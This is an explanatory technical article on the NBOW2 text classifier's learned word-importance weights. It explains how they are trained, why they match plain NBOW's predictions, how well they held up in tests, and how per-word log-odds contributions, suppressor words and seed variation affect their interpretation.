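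With more than two classes, the push on a word's weight is the word's score for the correct class minus its average score over all classes, divided by n. The average counts each class in proportion to its predicted probability. On a task with 20 discussion topics, "goalie" would gain weight from messages about hockey and lose some from any other messages that mention it. All 20 topics share the one weight, so a high value would not show that "goalie" is related to hockey. As future work, Sheikh and colleagues propose a separate anchor vector for each class, which would give each word a weight per class.

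### How words affect each other's weights

Training cannot set α_w directly, since α_w is computed from v_w and a. The push has to go through those two vectors. The slope of the sigmoid is α_w(1 − α_w), so one step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to the following amounts:

- for a: ((y − p)/n) Σ α_w(1 − α_w)(u·v_w) v_w
- for v_w: ((y − p)/n) [α_w u + α_w(1 − α_w)(u·v_w) a]

The anchor vector moves towards the vectors of words whose scores favored the correct label and away from those of words whose scores favored the wrong one. For a word vector, the first term in the square brackets moves the vector along u, as in NBOW, but scales the movement by α_w. The second term moves the vector towards or away from a. The factor α_w(1 − α_w) is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but 0.01 for a weight of 0.99, so weights close to 0 or 1 change slowly.

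If the label of "The dull plot" is negative, then y − p is −0.29. A single step, with a step size of 1 to make the changes visible, has these effects:

| Word | u·v_w | Push on α_w | Change in v_w | α_w before | α_w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.15 | −0.015 | (−0.007, −0.001) | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| dull | −3 | +0.294 | (−0.129, +0.062) | 0.881 | 0.908 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | (−0.129, 0) | 0.881 | 0.885 |

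The same step moves a from (0, 2) to (−0.06, 2.03). The weight of "plot" rises even though "plot" received no push, because "dull" moved the anchor vector in a direction that the two words' vectors share. The weight of "tedious", which isn't in the review, would also rise if its vector were close to that of "dull". Sheikh and colleagues computed weights from word vectors to get this benefit, but a neutral word can also gain a high weight because its vector is close to those of highly weighted words.

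"The" and "plot" both have scores close to zero, but the step moves "plot" 19 times as far along u because its weight is 19 times as large. The model therefore learns more slowly about words with low weights, and a word that gets a low weight early in training, perhaps by chance, may take a long time to recover.

### The same predictions without the weights

For all this extra machinery, NBOW2 with a sigmoid can compute exactly the same classifiers as NBOW. The proof has two parts.

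1. Any NBOW2 model has an NBOW equivalent. Replace each word vector v_w with α_w v_w and drop the anchor vector. The plain average of the new vectors equals the old weighted average for every text. With the same W and b, all the probabilities stay the same.
2. Any NBOW model has an NBOW2 equivalent. Keep the word vectors and set a = 0. Every weight is then sigmoid(0) = 1/2, which halves z. Doubling W makes up for that, and again no probability changes.

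Doing one after the other turns any trained NBOW2 model into another NBOW2 model that makes the same predictions with every weight equal to 1/2. The weights can even change places. The three models below give the same probability to every text made up of these three words:

| | Original | Equal weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.3) |
| u | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
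| Vector of "the" | (0.1, −1.5) | (0.005, −0.071) | (0.009, −0.139) |
| Vector of "dull" | (−2, 1) | (−1.76, 0.88) | (−6.28, 3.14) |
| Vector of "plot" | (0, 1) | (0, 0.88) | (0, 3.14) |
| Weight of "the" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Weight of "dull" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Weight of "plot" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

In the last column, "the" has almost twice the weight of "dull", but "dull" has a longer vector, which compensates for its lower weight. So the predictions alone do not determine the weights or even their order. The final weights depend on where training starts and the path it takes.

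Sheikh and colleagues found that NBOW2 classified new short film reviews more accurately than NBOW. NBOW2 cannot express more than NBOW, so any such advantage must come from training or from regularisation, the measures that designers take against overfitting. Sheikh and colleagues used two such measures in both kinds of task they tested. One was word dropout, which cannot by itself favour either model, because equivalent models still give the same probabilities when words are missing from a text.

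The other was a small penalty on the squares of the parameters, which does differ between the models. With W_positive = u/2 and W_negative = −u/2, the squares add up to 13.4 for the original model in the table, 9.2 for the one with equal weights, 60.4 for the one with reversed weights and 5.8 for the plain NBOW equivalent. NBOW always has the lowest total in this comparison, because multiplying by α_w shortens every word vector and the anchor vector disappears. The penalty thus makes the reversed weights unlikely, but it doesn't favor informative weights either. If the learned weights are informative, it is probably because of the way gradient descent adjusts a and the word vectors together. In the 2017 speech-recognition work by Sheikh and colleagues, NBOW and NBOW2 reached the same validation error after different numbers of passes through the data, which is consistent with their being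 two ways to learn the same set of classifiers.

### Related ways of learning word weights

The equivalence depends on training being able to change the word vectors. Li, Wu and Zheng (2020), in *Text Classification with Lexicon from Pre-Attention Mechanism*, use nearly the same formula but keep the word2vec vectors fixed. Their weight is sigmoid(v_w·a + b), where b is a learned bias, so a vector of zeros need not get a weight of 1/2. They also pass the weighted vectors, in word order, to a convolutional network or an LSTM instead of averaging them.

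Adding the weights raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 89.0% to 90.5% on IMDB and from 79.9% to 82.3% on Rotten Tomatoes. The network without weights could not adjust its word vectors, so some of this gain may come simply from rescaling them. Training the vectors might have raised accuracy as much, but the comparison does not include a network with trained vectors.

Fixed vectors also make the weights more stable, because training can no longer lengthen a vector to compensate for a low weight. Li, Wu and Zheng compared the top tenth of IMDB words by weight from the convolutional model and the LSTM model. The two lists shared 64% of their words, compared with about 10% for random lists. This overlap shows that the weights do not depend heavily on which network processes the weighted vectors, although both networks learned from the same reviews and the same word vectors. Li, Wu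 and Zheng propose using such lists as sentiment lexicons.

Weights can also be learned without labels. In *Learning Neural Word Salience Scores*, Samardzhiev, Gargett and Bollegala (2017) give each word a score that can take any value and isn't computed from the word's vector. A sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, each multiplied by the word's score. The word vectors stay fixed, and training adjusts the scores so that the vectors of adjacent sentences in a book have a larger dot product than those of sentences picked at random. A word's score rises when its vector fits the neighbouring sentence better than the random ones. The vector for "the" fits all of them about equally well, so its score rises little.

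The scores were trained on 81 million sentences from 11,038 books and tested on 18 sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 57.6 out of 100, compared with 38.0 for a plain average and 53.4 for weights based on how few sentences contain a word. The scores measure what a word adds to the topic of a sentence, so they don't show whether the word separates good reviews from bad ones.

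The sign of the scores is also ambiguous, because reversing it for every score reverses every sentence vector and leaves all the dot products unchanged. This may explain why, in the paper, the scores correlated positively with people's ratings of how concrete words are for two kinds of word vector (0.26 and 0.27) but negatively for a third (−0.35).

A third approach computes the weights before training starts. In *Weighted Neural Bag-of-n-grams Model*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2016) count how many positive and how many negative texts contain each word or n-gram, and add 0.5 to both counts. They divide each count by the number of texts in its class, then divide the larger result by the smaller and take the square root. In the invented collection of 1,000 reviews from the first table of word counts, "Tuesday" would get a weight of 1, "awful" 3.0 and "dreadful" 4.6. This weight depends mainly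 on how unevenly a word is split between the two classes, unlike information gain, which put "awful" far ahead. Like α_w, the weight has no sign, so strongly positive and strongly negative words both score high.

NBOW2 also uses α_w to compute every prediction, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues use their weights only to learn text vectors. They build on Paragraph Vector, which gives each text its own vector and trains it to predict the words in that text. They multiply each word's term in the training objective by its weight, so that a text's vector captures "awful" more reliably than "Tuesday". A logistic regression then classifies the finished vectors. On IMDB, the weighting raised accuracy from 88.97% to 90.10% with single words and from 92.14% to 92.95% with sequences of up to three words.

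## How well the learned weights performed in tests

NBOW and NBOW2 can express the same classifiers, so higher accuracy alone would not show that the importance weights are meaningful. In their 2016 paper, Sheikh and colleagues also mapped the word vectors, used the weights in a different classifier, and replaced them with tf-idf. None of these tests involved deleting words from a text to see how the prediction changes, which is the usual check of faithfulness.

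### A map of the word vectors

Sheikh and colleagues used t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, to plot the word vectors that NBOW and NBOW2 had learned from Rotten Tomatoes in two dimensions. Both maps had separate regions of positive and negative words. On the NBOW2 map, "a", "on", "it", "for" and "there" were also grouped together in the area with the lowest weights, while "staid", "inflated" and "softens" had higher weights and were near the negative words. When they coloured the NBOW map with the NBOW2 weights, they found no such grouping.

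"Learning Word Importance with the Neural Bag-of-Words Model" concludes that NBOW2 separates words by importance and NBOW does not, but much of this contrast follows from the weight formula. The formula gives similar weights to words with similar vectors, so any map that keeps neighbours together will show patches of similar weight. Even a random anchor vector would produce some patches. The NBOW vectors aren't tied to the weights in this way because they come from a different model.

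Function words got the low weights, which is more informative because the formula does not determine which words get them. But the evidence is a handful of labelled examples, and tf-idf also gives function words low weights, without using any information about the task.

### The weights as features for another classifier

The second test used a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Sheikh and colleagues represented each review by the importance weights of the words in it, with zeros for all other words, and trained the SVM on these lists of numbers. They compared the results with published accuracies for other word features:

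| Features given to the SVM | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 86.95 | 76.2 |
| Word presence, normalised | 87.8 | – |
| NBOW2 weights, random starting vectors | 88.2 | 76.7 |
| NBOW2 weights, GloVe starting vectors | 88.3 | 76.3 |
| Tf-idf, normalised | 88.6 | 77.1 |
| Tf-idf adjusted using the labels, normalised | 88.8 | 77.5 |

The first row comes from *Baselines and Bigrams*, in which Wang and Manning (2012) gave an SVM only the presence or absence of each word. Sheikh and colleagues did not include this plainer baseline. The tf-idf rows come from *Credibility Adjusted Term Frequency* (Kim and Zhang, 2014). Normalising means scaling every text's feature vector to the same length.

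The result of this test depends mostly on the SVM, which learns a coefficient c_w for every word, so a word's contribution is c_w α_w. The importance weight α_w has no sign, so the SVM has to learn that "great" is good and "awful" is bad. The SVM can also cancel out the weights, because doubling c_w makes up for halving α_w. Only the penalty on the squares of the coefficients discourages this. To have the same effect as a word with a weight of 0.5, a word with a weight of 0.05 needs a coefficient ten times as large, which incurs 100 times the penalty. The importance weights therefore only discourage the SVM from relying on words with low weights.

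Word presence does nearly as well as the learned NBOW2 weights. On Rotten Tomatoes, the NBOW2 weights score 0.1 or 0.5 points higher than word presence, depending on the starting vectors. On IMDB, they score at most 0.5 points higher than normalised word presence. Wang and Manning estimate that a difference must be about 0.8 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.4 on IMDB to be statistically significant, so only the IMDB gain is large enough, and only narrowly.

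Better weights might not have scored much higher. Kim and Zhang's adjustment, which raises the tf-idf weight of words that occur mostly in one class, gained only 0.2 and 0.4 points. The test also uses the weights outside NBOW2, so it can measure how useful they are for the task but not how NBOW2 relies on them.

### Accuracy, and tf-idf in place of the learned weights

Sheikh and colleagues then measured the accuracy of NBOW2 itself:

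| Model | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBOW, random starting vectors | 88.9 | 76.2 | 83.2 |
| NBOW2, random starting vectors | 88.7 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| NBOW, GloVe starting vectors | 89.0 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| NBOW2, GloVe starting vectors | 89.1 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| NBOW2 with fixed tf-idf weights | 87.6 | 79.4 | – |

With GloVe vectors, NBOW2 is more accurate than NBOW on all three datasets, but its lead is only about 25 of 25,000 reviews on IMDB and 15 of 7,528 messages on 20 Newsgroups. With random vectors, it is less accurate than NBOW on those two datasets. Only its gains on Rotten Tomatoes, of 1.5 and 2.0 points, are large enough to take seriously.

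Sheikh and colleagues took the NBOW figures for the two film-review datasets from a paper that Iyyer and colleagues had published a year earlier. They kept their training settings similar to that paper's, but other differences between the two implementations could account for some of the weighted model's gain. On 20 Newsgroups, they trained both models themselves and described the difference as not statistically significant.

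They also state that NBOW2 has the best accuracy among bag-of-words approaches, but this holds only for models that use single words and have no hidden layers. Their comparison leaves out the deep averaging network, which also ignores word order and was 0.3 points ahead of NBOW2 on IMDB and 0.2 points behind on Rotten Tomatoes. The comparison puts Wang and Manning's linear classifier with word pairs in a separate group. That classifier was 2.1 points ahead of NBOW2 on IMDB and 1.1 points behind on Rotten Tomatoes. All these scores are now well below the state of the art. HyperAI's leaderboard *Sentiment Analysis On Imdb* lists 95.79% for RoBERTa-base, a transformer.

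The last row of the table shows a run with fixed tf-idf weights in place of α_w. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on IMDB and 1.1 on Rotten Tomatoes. Sheikh and colleagues conclude from this that the learned weights "are themselves informative". But plain NBOW, which weights all words equally, scored 89.0% on IMDB, almost the same as NBOW2. Equal weights contain no information about words, so the result on IMDB may show only that tf-idf is a poor choice for this model. Shuffling the learned weights among the words and retraining with them fixed would have been a more direct test.

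### Finding names that a speech recogniser does not know

The anchor vector was first developed to help solve a problem in speech recognition. A recogniser can output only the words in its vocabulary, and the French recogniser that Sheikh and colleagues used took its vocabulary from newspaper articles published up to 2008. That vocabulary lacked many names that appeared in news videos from 2014, such as Sabine Kehm, the spokesperson for the racing driver Michael Schumacher. They planned to transcribe a video once, use the transcript to guess which missing names the video was likely to contain, add those names to the vocabulary and transcribe the video again.

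A bag-of-words model made the guesses, treating each new name as a class. It was trained on 45,000 articles from the newspaper *L'Express*, which contained about 9,300 new names, and tested on 3,000 videos from the broadcaster Euronews. The videos contained 4,694 missing names, counting each name once per video, but the articles covered only 2,010 of them.

For the 2015 version, which used softmax weights, Sheikh and colleagues listed the most heavily weighted words in four videos. In the video that mentioned Kehm, these words included "ski", "coma" and "Méribel", and the model ranked her name first. With the correct transcript of another video, the highly weighted words were "Kiev" and "parti" (party), and the model ranked the missing name "Maïdan" first. But the speech recogniser transcribed both words incorrectly. With its transcript, the only highly weighted word was "cfa", and "Maïdan"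 fell to 4,780th place. A model that weighted all words equally ranked the name 4th with the correct transcript and 16th with the faulty one.

This accident comes closest of all these tests to erasure. Two highly weighted words disappeared and the output changed drastically, as it should if the weights reflect what the model relies on. But this is one hand-picked example, and the recogniser also got other words wrong.

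In *Improved Neural Bag-of-Words Model to Retrieve Out-of-Vocabulary Words*, Sheikh, Illina and colleagues (2016) called the retrieval model NBOW2 and combined it with NBOW. The combined model, NBOW2+, stores two vectors for each word. It takes a plain average of the first set and a weighted average of the second, then concatenates them before the output layer.

In 2017, Sheikh and colleagues compared all three models, now with sigmoid weights. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct name comes at the top. For a video with one missing name, the score is 1 divided by the name's rank, or 0.25 if the name is ranked fourth.

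| Starting vectors and measure | NBOW | NBOW2 | NBOW2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram: precision, correct transcripts | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.621 |
| Skip-gram: precision, recogniser's transcripts | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.569 |
| Skip-gram: passes through the training data | 410 | 648 | 273 |
| Random: precision, correct transcripts | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.574 |
| Random: precision, recogniser's transcripts | 0.526 | 0.402 | 0.526 |
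| Random: passes through the training data | 276 | 123 | 210 |

With skip-gram vectors, the importance weights made no difference to the quality of the rankings. The three models tied, though NBOW2+ trained faster. For these runs, Sheikh and colleagues first trained the output layer and the anchor vector with the word vectors fixed, then trained everything together. With random vectors, they had to train everything at once, and NBOW2 did clearly worse than NBOW.

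The one plotted set of sigmoid weights, for a 48-word text about Schumacher's accident, helps explain the tie. The highest weights went to "Michael", "formule", "critique" and "hospitaliser" (to hospitalise), and the lowest to "rester" (to stay), "tenir" (to hold), "monde" (world) and "présent". That order looks sensible, but the largest weight was less than one and a half times the smallest. Preprocessing had already removed the function words, which are the easiest candidates for low weights. A list of top words can therefore make a model seem to concentrate on a few keywords when it is close to taking a plain average.

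Speech recognition errors provide a rough check on whether NBOW2 relied more heavily on a few words than NBOW did. If so, errors in those words should worsen its score more. With skip-gram vectors, the recogniser's errors worsened NBOW2's score by 0.056 and NBOW's by 0.054, which is practically the same. With random vectors, they worsened NBOW2's score by 0.105 and NBOW's by 0.050. That would fit a heavier reliance on a few words, but it could also be a side effect of poor training.

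For the second transcription, Sheikh and colleagues added the 128 highest-ranked names for each of 467 videos. The error rate on previously unknown names fell from 100% to 63.6%. Adding only the names that each video contained, as far as *L'Express* covered them, gave 63.1%, so better rankings could have helped very little. Adding all 9,300 names raised the error rate to 117.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because names inserted in the wrong places also count as errors. Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older topic model, reached 63.9%. Sheikh and colleagues expected plain NBOW to perform about as well as NBOW2+, so the improvement is evidence for choosing names by context, not for importance weights.

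### Human judgements of word importance

All of these NBOW2 results come from the group that designed the model, and no one appears to have replicated them independently. No one seems to have compared the model's weights with human judgements of word importance either, although a dataset of such judgements exists. *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018) cites NBOW2 as an example of word importance in text classification but does not test it. Kafle and Huenerfauth wanted a better way to grade automatic captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, because the standard error rate counts a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong name.

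Two annotators scored the importance of over 25,000 words from telephone conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. A word's importance was how far a reader would fail to understand the speaker's turn without it. A score below 0.3 meant that the word was easy to leave out, and a score of 0.6 or more meant that leaving it out would change the message significantly.

The two annotators' agreement on the roughly 3,100 words they both scored was 0.89, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the scores are identical. For example, if one annotator always scored 0.2 higher than the other and each set of scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the ordinary correlation would be 1 but the concordance only 0.82. An LSTM that processed each turn in both directions learned to predict the scores, reaching an agreement of 0.839 with the annotators.

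NBOW2 could not match such scores closely, because it gives a word the same weight everywhere, while the word's importance to a speaker's meaning varies from turn to turn. That importance may also depend on how the speaker says the word. *Modeling Acoustic-Prosodic Cues for Word Importance Prediction in Spoken Dialogues* (Kafle, Alm and Huenerfauth) predicts importance from the sound of the speech.

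A word can also matter for understanding a sentence without mattering for classifying it. If "film" is removed from "The film was awful", a reader no longer knows what was awful, but sentiment classification doesn't suffer. Even close agreement with the annotators would show only that the weights are plausible, because the annotators judged what the words meant to a reader, not how a classifier used them.

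## Reading the weights as an explanation of one decision

An importance weight is the same in every text, so it cannot by itself explain why NBOW2 classified one text as it did. The model's own arithmetic can. Substituting the weighted average z = (1/n) Σ α_w v_w into the two-class logit b + u·z gives

b + (1/n) Σ α_w (u·v_w)

Each occurrence of a word therefore adds α_w (u·v_w)/n to the logit, and this is the word's contribution. For the invented review "The dull plot", with u = (1.5, 0) and no bias, the contributions are:

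| Word | α_w | u·v_w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.047 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| dull | 0.881 | −3 | −0.881 |
| plot | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.878** |

"Dull" and "plot" have the same importance weight, yet "dull" accounts for practically the whole logit and "plot" for none of it. Even "the" contributes more than "plot", despite its far lower weight. (The contribution of "dull" has the same digits as its weight only because its score is −3 and the review has three words.)

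The weight also doesn't show whether a word pushes the prediction toward positive or negative. If "lovely" had the vector (2, 1), its weight would still be 0.881, but "The lovely plot" would get a logit of +0.883 and a 0.71 probability of being positive. A list of weights would look the same for both reviews.

Contributions are also better defined than weights. The weight of "dull" differs across the three equivalent models in the earlier table, but its contribution, α_w (u·v_w), is −2.64 in all three because the predictions depend on it.

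Only the zero point of the contributions remains arbitrary, because the predictions do not determine it, as in plain NBOW. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the same ambiguity for all models that add up one term per input. A common fix is to shift the terms so that each averages zero over the training data. In an averaging model, one can shift all the products by the same amount so that the average word in the training texts contributes zero. A word's contribution then measures how far it moves the logit compared with an average word.

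### Log-odds and probabilities

The contributions add up exactly to the logit but not to the probability, because a word's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the text. "The" and "plot" alone give a logit of 0.002, or a probability of 0.50. Adding the contribution of "dull", −0.881, lowers the probability by 0.21, to 0.29. In a text whose other words and bias add up to a logit of 3, the same contribution would lower the probability by only 0.06, from 0.95 to 0.89.

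Splitting a change in probability between two words is also a problem, because each word's share depends on the arbitrary order in which they are added. If each word adds 2 to the logit and the rest of the logit is zero, the first word added raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending. Raising a feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by five. Alice's predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.357, while Bob's rises from 0.25 to 0.625, which moves him into the high-risk group.

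They also tested whether people can reason with such coefficients. Thirty-six AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan saw two-feature models and estimated how the output would change when one feature changed. When asked how large the change would be, participants most often answered "don't know" for logistic models, and next most often gave a wrong answer. Most answers were right for versions that replaced the sigmoid with a straight line. But the participants did not know either model's formula and had to guess it from three practice cases, so the study is better evidence about how people use unexplained coefficients than about logistic models themselves.

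The straight-line version adds 0.192 to the probability for each unit of the logit and stops at 0 and 1. It gives "The dull plot" a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.29, with "dull" lowering it by 0.17. This is easier to read, but any text with an original probability below 0.07 or above 0.93 gets exactly 0 or 1. For NBOW2, it seems simpler to report contributions in log-odds and label them as such.

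### Contributions with several classes

With three or more classes, a word contributes separately to each class's logit. Its contribution to class k is α_w (W_k·v_w)/n. Suppose "goalie" has a weight of 0.9 in a ten-word message, and its scores W_k·v_w are 4 for hockey, 1 for baseball and −2 for space. Its contributions to the three logits are then +0.36, +0.09 and −0.18.

As in NBOW, only the differences between these numbers matter. The word "goalie" adds 0.27 to the log-odds of hockey against baseball and 0.54 to the log-odds of hockey against space. A good explanation therefore has to name the alternative, such as why the model chose hockey rather than baseball. Some words may matter greatly for one comparison and not at all for another.

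Sheikh and colleagues propose class-specific anchor vectors, which would make the weight sigmoid(v_w·a_k), where a_k is the anchor vector for class k. A word's weight could then be high for hockey but low for space. It would still always be positive, so a reader would need the score W_k·v_w to tell whether the word counts for or against the class. "Pitcher," for example, might get a high hockey weight because it is strong evidence against hockey.

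### Words that occur together

An exact contribution describes what one trained model computes. Overlapping words such as "waste" and "time" make it hard to read that contribution as a fact about the texts as well.

Suppose the two words each occur once in the same training reviews and never apart. Only the sum of their products α_w (u·v_w) affects any prediction on those reviews. The three models below would therefore have the same accuracy in training:

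| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for "waste" | −8 | −4 | −10 |
| Product for "time" | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Joint contribution, 20-word review | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Contribution of "time" without "waste" | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

One model treats "time" as neutral, another as bad and the third as good, and the training reviews provide no basis for choosing among them. The difference can affect later predictions, because the models score a new review differently if it contains "time" but not "waste".

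When two words occur in the same texts, their starting vectors largely determine how plain NBOW splits the credit between them. Each training step moves both vectors by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the starting vectors are random, the split is random too. With GloVe vectors, it reflects how people use the two words on the web. A penalty on large parameters changes this somewhat, as does word dropout, which sometimes removes only one of the two words.

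Real words rarely overlap perfectly, but approximate overlap causes much the same problem. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs. One of these is nearly the square of a fourth input, which has no direct effect. They fitted an additive neural network to the correct three inputs, then replaced the near-square with the fourth input and fitted another. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, even though the second model's explanation includes an input with no direct effect and omits an input that directly affects the outcome.

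They suggest showing experts several models that fit about equally well instead of a single one. For a text classifier, one can also add up the contributions of words that tend to occur together and report the total. In the table, the contribution of "time" differs across the models, but the combined contribution of "waste" and "time" is consistent.

### Words that cancel noise

A word can even have a large contribution without being related to the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier gives the sensors weights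 of 1 and −1, even though the second reading contains none of the signal.

The same can happen with words. Suppose "great" appears once in every positive review and in no negative one, except that it also appears in the title *The Great Gatsby*, which half of the reviews mention once. Suppose also that people like this film as often as they like others, and that every review has the same length. A model with a bias of −2 could then give each "great" a contribution of +4 and each "Gatsby" a contribution of −4:

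| Review | "great" | "Gatsby" | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, another film | 1 | 0 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Negative, another film | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Positive, *The Great Gatsby* | 2 | 1 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Negative, *The Great Gatsby* | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The model classifies all four kinds of review correctly. Using only the count of "great", it could get at most three right, because a single "great" might be praise or part of the title. "Gatsby" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so its information gain is zero, yet its contribution is as large as that of "great". Anyone who took the −4 as a fact about the reviews would wrongly conclude that critics dislike the film.

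A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has almost none. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the class to 0.92.

To fix this, they replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which they call an activation pattern. In the film example, the covariance is 1 for "great" and 0 for "Gatsby". *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves the same result for a similar two-input problem. But a word that the model ignores can still have a high covariance with the output if it tends to appear beside words that the model uses. The pattern also gives each word a single number for the whole collection, so it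 cannot explain one decision.

One can fairly reply that the −4 was meant to describe the model, not critics. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an input's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to what the model predicts. "Gatsby" has the influence but not the statistical relation. Deleting that one word and leaving the rest of the calculation alone would raise the logit by 4, so the contribution is faithful as an account of the model.

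Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think this reply concedes too much. They argue that people use explanations to check for bias, find errors in data or make discoveries, and that all three require knowing how the inputs relate to the label. They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input whose effect cancels out. In the film example, switching from another film to *The Great Gatsby* adds one "great" and one "Gatsby" and leaves the logit unchanged. The model therefore doesn't penalise reviews of that film, even though the contribution of "Gatsby" suggests that it does.

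Both sides are right, but about different changes to the text. The contribution of "Gatsby" correctly predicts what happens when only that word changes, but it is misleading about what happens when the subject of the review changes. Telling which reading applies requires knowing which words occur together in the data, and the model's weights don't include that information. It is less clear how often this matters for text, because the demonstrations use simulated inputs, brain recordings and synthetic images.

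### Different random seeds, different words

If several explanations fit the data equally well, training the same model twice may produce two different ones. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the texts, and a number called the seed determines them.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional networks and LSTMs with ten seeds each and identical settings. On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy averaged 89.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on average across their experiments, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The pattern was similar whether they ranked words by attention weights, gradients or LIME. They compared lists of top words using Jaccard distance. If the 40% to 60% figure is a Jaccard distance between lists of equal length,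 only 25% to 43% of the words on one list are missing from the other.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found somewhat more agreement between transformers. They trained pairs of classifiers that started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the random starting values of the final layers. For texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction, they compared the quarter of the words ranked most important for each. The two lists shared 72% to 81% of their words, depending on the attribution method (a Jaccard similarity of 56% to 68%).

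For plain gradients, the average overlap was 68% between two trained classifiers and 69% between a trained classifier and a copy whose final layers had random values. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the parts that the networks have in common. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the explanations disagree partly because the text is redundant. When a review praises a film in several ways, any of the praising words can support the prediction.

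No one seems to have measured how much NBOW2's importance weights and word contributions vary between seeds. The closest evidence is the overlap that Li, Wu and Zheng found between the top words of two different networks, but those networks used fixed word vectors. The importance weights should vary more than the contributions, because models with different weights can make identical predictions, while models that make identical predictions must have the same contributions, apart from the choice of zero. Training ten models and comparing both word rankings across them would test this with little compute.

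Scoring larger units and repeating the training are two simple ways to get steadier explanations. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences of IMDB reviews, and two classifiers with different starting values agreed on the entire top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes a method for finding the keywords of a class that trains repeatedly and keeps only words selected in a large enough share of runs. The resulting list describes the class more reliably, but it no longer describes any one of the trained models.

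### Negation and word order

The predictions so far have been correct, but on "not bad" an averaging model gets the prediction wrong too. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the logit by the difference between the two words' products, divided by n, so the change has the same sign in every text. If the replacement makes "this movie was good" more negative, it also makes "this movie was not good" more negative. Therefore, no NBOW or NBOW2 model, whatever its weights, can classify "good" and "not bad" as positive while classifying "bad" and "not good" as negative.

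A deep averaging network (DAN) could in principle do this, thanks to its hidden layers. Iyyer and colleagues tested whether theirs had learned to. They collected 92 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained both a negation and "but", and compared the DAN with a recursive network, which combines words by following the sentence's grammatical structure:

| | DAN | Recursive network |
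|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 92 sentences | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy, 48 positive sentences | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Share of negative predictions | 60.9% | 55.4% |

The task had five classes, so these accuracies are better than they look. The DAN scored higher here than on the whole dataset. The two networks differ by only two correct sentences on both the full set (49 against 47) and the positive sentences (18 against 20). The test shows that both lean towards "negative" when a sentence contains a negation, but the gaps are too small to show that either handles negation better.

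Feeding the deep averaging network (DAN) one word at a time showed that it had learned to treat "not" and "n't" as strongly negative. This works for "this movie was not good" but fails for "the movie was not bad", which the DAN labelled negative. The recursive network also labelled that sentence negative, though less strongly. Both models misclassified a positive review that begins with "too bad" and ends by calling the film "not a total loss".

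If an NBOW2 model had learned the same shortcut, "not" and "bad" would both have negative contributions. This misreads the sentence but describes exactly how the model scored it, so a reader can see where the mistake came from. An explanation that showed "not bad" as a single positive phrase would be more plausible but less faithful to the model.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

The obvious fix is to give "not bad" its own score, as fastText does for word pairs, but there are a great many phrases to score. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) uses a Rotten Tomatoes training set of 8,530 sentences, which contain 16,631 different words and 147,426 different three-word sequences. An ordinary linear classifier can learn very little about the 93% of these sequences that occur only once.

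Their method, Aug-Linear, gets the phrase vectors from a language model:

1. Fine-tune BERT, an early transformer, on the labelled texts.
2. Feed it each n-gram separately, without the surrounding text, and store the resulting vector φ.
3. Represent a text by the sum of its n-gram vectors.
4. Train a linear classifier with a single weight vector w on these sums.

The logit is then a bias plus the sum of w·φ over the text's n-grams. Like u·v_w in NBOW, w·φ is a fixed number for each n-gram, so a table of these numbers can replace BERT after training. Each n-gram's contribution to the logit is exact, and BERT can supply a vector for a phrase that never occurred in training.

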